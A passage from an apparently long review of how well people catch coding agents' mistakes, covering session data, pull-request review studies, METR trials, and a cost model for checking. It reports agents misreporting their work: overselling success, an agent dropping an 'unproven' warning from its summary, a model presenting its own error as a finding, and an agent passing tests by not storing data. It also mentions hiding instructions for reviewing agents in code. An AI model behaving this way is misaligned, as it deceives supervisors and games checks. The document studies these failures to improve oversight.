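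Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the saved version, and users deleted about 30% without replacing them. In 92 of a sample of 100 such deletions, the code did not reappear in any form. Some of this code was probably wrong, but some may have been temporary, such as a script for tracking down a bug. The figures cover only the sessions that Baumann and colleagues could clearly match to saved code, a little under half of the total.

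These records probably make agents look more successful than they are, because they leave out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If the missing sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 51.2.

Users can't object to mistakes they don't notice. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code before and after each change with a program that looks for known security weaknesses. Where agents had written at least 99% of the saved code, the scans found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The difference may partly reflect different kinds of code, and a single rule about automated workflows produced a third of all the findings. Still, users had accepted this code, and they pushed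 back about equally often regardless of how much of it the agent had written.

Most of these sessions also involve closer supervision than the benchmarks do. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, so the user had far more chances to step in than a developer who delegates an hour of work and looks only at the result.

#### Comments on pull requests

Agents that work in the cloud usually show their results in a pull request. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of sessions with GitHub Copilot's cloud agent from May 2025 to September 2026. Developers started 29.5% of the sessions by mentioning the agent in a comment on a pull request, and 12.8% by mentioning it in a review. Another 18.0% began when someone assigned the agent an issue. Only 1.9% began when an automated workflow, such as a test run, failed.

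Much of the agent's work therefore begins after a person has looked at a proposed change. It is unclear how much of this work is the agent fixing its own mistakes, because a comment can also ask for something new or concern code that a person wrote. Few sessions start from an automatic failure report, the kind of message that led agents to fix many of their mistakes in experiments.

#### Claims of success

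An agent's closing message can mislead the user even when the session record shows what really happened. An analysis by the research group Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. In *AgentLens* (2026), 10 of 32 reviews of agents' sessions identified mistakes in running or checking the work, including running one test when the user had asked for a full build and reporting completion without evidence.

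Overselling seems to be much rarer than silent misses are in the benchmarks, probably because most silent misses don't require a false statement. An agent that misreads a request can truthfully report that its tests passed, and nothing in the record will contradict that report.

### Research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports on the company's internal use of coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

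Agents that monitor training runs well aren't necessarily good at finding their own mistakes. A training run produces measurements that an agent can compare with expected values, much like the scores in the arcade games that Cao and colleagues used. The 46% completion rate also doesn't show how many of the other tasks the agents submitted as finished. This matters to a supervisor because an agent that admits it is stuck is much less of a problem than one that submits a wrong result.

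Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the criteria. One task was to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text those models could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then misinterpreted the missing answers, which were evidence of its mistake, and presented them as an important finding about the models' abilities.

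*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a month later, none of six models met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of capabilities.

Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate chart-making. A person can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable, so a mistake does little harm.

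### A wrong conclusion that cost three weeks

Mistakes in longer projects can be much harder to see. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (Yeung, 2026) describes five weeks of work on open problems in mathematics with Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code. The project improved 13 published results, but a wrong note written by the agent delayed the first improvement by three weeks.

The main problem is to find the largest possible set of DNA barcodes, which are short words in a four-letter alphabet that should remain distinguishable despite errors. Each word has six letters, and turning any word in the set into another must take at least three insertions, deletions or substitutions. There are 4,096 possible words, and the largest known set had 114.

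The project narrowed the search to sets with a particular symmetry, for example those that stay the same when certain letters are swapped in every word. Words then form groups that are added to the set together. With the most useful symmetries, the search had to cover only 1,021 groups of four words instead of 4,096 separate words. There are 33 types of symmetry to try.

An early search, which was labelled as covering every type, gave 112 words as the size of the best symmetric set. But the program could express only 22 of the 33 types, and a size limit excluded some of the cases within those. In other cases, the solver ran out of time and returned the best set it had found. The results file marked these answers as unproven, but the agent left this warning out of the summary that the human supervisor read. The project didn't find its first record, a set of 116 words, until three weeks later.

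The results file also listed 100, 92 and 8 as the answers to three cases that were mathematically equivalent and had to have the same answer. A simple comparison would have exposed the problem.

Similar mistakes happened twice more. For one type of symmetry, four short searches all stopped at 112, and the project's notes listed 112 as the maximum. A second agent session, which had no access to the earlier conversations, ran a better search on the same type and found a set of 120. The notes also listed the method as not working for seven-letter words, where it had reached 355 and the record was 356. A stronger search later reached 364.

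The project's instructions required two independent programs to check each finished set. That check is easy because a program can compare every pair of words. But a valid set of 112 words passes it just as a valid set of 120 does. The wrong conclusions were that certain sets didn't exist, and checking the sets the agent had found could never refute those conclusions.

Yeung suggests rechecking settled conclusions on a schedule and recording unproven results as unknown. Another proposal is to include a problem with a known good answer in every batch. This check once exposed a broken search program, which reached only 99 on a problem where 113 was possible. But the search that wrongly stopped at 112 had passed the same check, so passing doesn't show that a search ran long enough.

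This is one project with one supervisor, and nobody counted how many intermediate conclusions the agent recorded, so the error rate is unknown. Some of the agent's negative results held up, including its failure to find a set of 124. Yeung points out that people leave warnings out of summaries too. The problem was worse here because the agent wrote its conclusions faster than the supervisor reread them.

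## What human developers catch, and where their checks help most

The supervisor in Yeung's project lost three weeks to a wrong summary, although the file containing the warning was available. People can catch the mistakes that agents miss only if they can recognise a faulty change and take the time to look at it. There is better evidence that they can recognise faulty changes than that they usually take the time to look.

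### Whether experts can tell good changes from bad

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the changes had passed the hidden tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had once merged, which suggests that some rejections were a matter of taste. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

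The study also gives a rough idea of how well experts catch the failures that hidden tests detect. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have merged a failed change in only one of those tasks. They were much stricter with these changes than with the ones that passed, whereas the models that reviewed BOBA-Bench code treated passing and failing code almost the same.

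The conditions were favourable, though. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It didn't choose the 31 failed changes at random, and the older models' mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current agents. Rejecting a third of acceptable changes would also cause a lot of unnecessary work in a real project.

### How often anybody looks

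*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by agents, and the remaining 16% had a review involving a person. The share that people checked is probably higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

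People's pull requests don't get much more attention than agents' do. The next table compares 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same repositories.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people took part (share of reviewed requests) | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave an agent an instruction | 26% | 2% |

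The 16% therefore reflects the repositories in which agents open most of their pull requests more than how people treat agents' work. The main difference is in what reviewers write. On agents' pull requests, about a quarter of the human comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error. A reviewer may give such an instruction after studying the code or without reading it. The other comments include short approvals and detailed criticism, and Duma and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these reviews caught a mistake.

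How carefully people check an agent's work also depends on their role in the project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents. It reports that core developers engaged more deeply in reviews and suggested alternative solutions, while occasional contributors tended to merge changes before verification was complete. METR's maintainers belong to the more careful group.

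*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people, 25% of whom said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53), which suggests that reading helps. But the habits are self-reported, and careful readers may also use different tools or delegate different work.

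### More approvals and fewer comments

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025, drawn from the same collection of pull requests that Duma and colleagues used. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

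The change is larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews and as their workload grows. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers had longer queues.

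But agents also improved during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more changes because more of them were right. Yu and colleagues offer three arguments against this explanation. First, approval rates for agents' pull requests rose while those for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, better agents would produce the same pattern. Second, approval seemed to depend on how many reviews someone had done rather than on the date, but the two rise together for each reviewer and are hard to separate.

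The third argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). This fits habituation, but a reviewer who finds less to criticise will also write less. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many faulty changes the reviewers approved, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

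An eye-tracking experiment provides some evidence that reviewers don't start out careless with AI code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four pull requests written entirely by people, some of which had passages falsely labelled as the work of a language model. The label led developers to spend more time on those passages but didn't change how thoroughly they read them. Each session lasted an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of reviewing.

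### The time that checking takes

METR has run two trials of how AI tools affect developers' speed. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

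Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output, or about 11 minutes of an average two-hour task. Checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The trial also shows how misleading developers' own impressions of time can be.

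These results are for tools from early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed the developers down.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it was hard to time tasks because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than measured, but it didn't report how much of the remaining time went into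 checking.

Writing code faster leaves more code to check. According to Kwa (2026), contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If people read every line as slowly as before, reviewing would take eight times as long. Gəruslu (2026) argues in *Human Oversight and Overload* that AI speeds up the production of code while people's capacity to review it stays limited, so beyond some point the extra checking takes more time than AI saves. The paper synthesizes eight sources from the summer of 2025, seven of them by practitioners, and doesn't measure where that point lies.

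*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) uses interviews and a survey to link the heavier load to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen, and only 20% kept or examined logs of what their agents did. The study also hypothesizes that developers look less closely at each approval request as requests accumulate during a session.

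### Should human review end?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. The argument is strongest on the weaknesses of human review. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, yet older research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and intent and seldom catch deep logical errors. An agent's code usually looks plausible and passes its tests, so a busy reviewer will tend to approve it. The requirement then slows the team down and gives it a false sense of safety.

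Monperrus proposes having independent agents review the code instead. People would step in when an agent reports uncertainty, when a change is high-risk or a design is new, and when the law requires a named person to take responsibility for the code.

The results from METR's maintainers suggest that people can find more faults than Monperrus allows, at least when they are paid to look carefully. The bigger problem with replacing human reviewers with agents is that Monperrus relies heavily on agents' success at writing fixes, but the models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were barely better than chance at judging finished work. The plan to call in a person when an agent is uncertain has the same problem, since an agent that has misread a request may be confident in the result.

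Monperrus proposes that several models should have to agree before a change goes in. If three reviewers were each as good as Claude Opus 5.5, the best in that experiment, and their errors were independent, this rule would still let through 46% of the wrong changes and block 22% of the right ones. In practice, even more wrong changes would probably get through, because models often overlook the same mistakes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists.

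Agents don't clearly help human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

#### Whether only real use can settle the matter

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that for most software, no check before release can show that the code is right. A check compares the code with written requirements, under assumptions about the conditions in which the code will run. The requirements can leave out something users want (the "requirement gap"), and the assumptions can differ from real conditions (the "model gap").

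In one example, an agent had to speed up a database and made it six times as fast by not storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when needed, and it passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users give it, and the test data didn't resemble real data. A second agent that works from the same requirements and tests has no new information to help it notice the problem.

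Small experiments support this argument. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in short functions. Other bugs broke an unstated industry convention, such as how insurers divide an annual premium by days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

Even a mathematical proof that code matches its specification can't catch a mistake in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an encryption program called FrodoKEM and proved that it matched its specification. But the specification always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Tests with known correct answers revealed the error when they failed for the larger versions.

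However, many of the failures in earlier sections don't need this explanation. In FeatureArc, for example, the description often stated the requirement that the agent's code failed to meet. Krentsel and colleagues call this third kind of failure, in which the checks don't enforce a stated requirement, an evaluation gap. They agree that better checks before release could in principle close it.

Real use is also a slow way to find mistakes. The defects in Foresight-SWE typically stayed in the code for about three months, and users may never report a wrong result that looks plausible. Krentsel and colleagues accept that successful use doesn't prove a program correct. They recommend releasing changes in stages, first on copies of real traffic and then to a small group of users, with a tested way to undo the release.

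So using the software is the final test of whether it does what people wanted, but it is a poor first check. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want people to concentrate on stating what the software should do and deciding about risky changes. On routine changes, agents' poor judgement of finished work is evidence against Monperrus's position for now.

### Where to put the checks

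Developers catch different mistakes depending on whether they check the request before the agent starts, each change before the next one builds on it, the results of independent acceptance tests, or the final product.

Rereading the request before the agent writes any code takes a few minutes and can prevent a misunderstanding. Krentsel and colleagues cite research in which asking clarifying questions before coding reduced bugs. This is the best stage to catch a missing requirement, but rereading the request can't stop an agent from overlooking a requirement that is already clear.

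Checking each change is the surest way to stop the agent from building on a mistake. The developer has to check older behaviour as well as the new feature, because in many of the BOBA-Bench failures only older behaviour broke.

Acceptance tests are good at finding such regressions because they run again after every request. They work best when the expected results come from someone other than the agent that wrote the code, as the known answers did for FrodoKEM. A developer doesn't have to write the test code, since a few inputs and the right result for each may be enough. But the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a wrong test can lead an agent to break correct code.

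Checking only the final product saves the most time and suits work that a person can judge at a glance, like Epoch AI's charts. But in a long chain of requests, the check comes after later work has been built on any early mistake. It may also miss faults that have no visible sign.

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 developers experienced with coding agents, and 11 wanted agents to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, named by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

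### What a late mistake has to cost

Whether checking every request is worthwhile depends mostly on how much trouble a mistake causes if nobody finds it until later. Suppose a developer gives an agent twenty requests, each with a 5% chance of a silent miss. A check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the misses. These figures are invented, although ten minutes is close to the checking time per task in METR's first trial. The 80% is the least certain, because no study has established what share of a current agent's silent misses people catch in everyday work.

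Twenty checks take 200 minutes. On average, there is one miss in the twenty requests, and the checks catch 0.8 of it, so each caught miss costs 200/0.8, or 250 minutes of checking. Checking every request therefore pays if a miss found late costs more than 250 minutes, a little over four hours. If t is the time per check, m the chance of a miss and c the share of misses that the check catches, the general rule is

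checking pays if the cost of a late miss > t / (m·c)

The number of requests cancels out. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that a repair takes no extra work when the check finds the mistake early. In practice, the agent may need several messages to fix it, which raises the threshold. False alarms also raise it, but only slightly, because agents rarely broke correct code in response to one.

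If the agent repairs every caught miss, the checks raise the chance of getting all twenty requests right from 36% to 82%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Checking pays if a late miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 250 minutes |
| An uncaught miss raises the next request's chance of a miss to 20% | about 210 minutes |
| An uncaught miss raises it to 20% for all later requests | about 110 minutes |
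| A tired reviewer catches 40% of misses | 500 minutes |
| Acceptance tests have already caught half of the misses | 500 minutes |
| The agent misses 1% of requests instead of 5% | 1,250 minutes |

The second and third rows show the effect of inherited errors. The rise of 15 percentage points is near the middle of the range Cuadron and Gupta found after unnoticed mistakes. If the effect lasts for the whole chain, twenty unchecked requests will contain about 2.1 misses instead of one, and each early catch prevents later misses. Assuming the effect lasts that long is pessimistic, because they measured it only on the next request.

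Early checks also help more than late ones because later requests can inherit uncaught errors. In the pessimistic case, an uncaught miss in the second request leads to about 1.8 further misses on average, compared with 0.15 for one in the nineteenth.

Tiredness is another reason not to spread checks evenly. A developer who checks all twenty requests, but is tired enough to catch only 40% of the misses, will catch 0.4 misses on average in 200 minutes. A developer who checks ten requests while alert enough to catch 80% will catch the same number in half the time. The developer would do better still by choosing the ten requests that most of the later work depends on.

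The work needed to fix a mistake found late also varies by request. A misplaced button may take five minutes to fix whenever somebody notices it, so a separate ten-minute check is hardly worthwhile. An error in how a program stores customers' payments could take days to undo, so that change would be worth checking even if the agent got such requests right 99% of the time.
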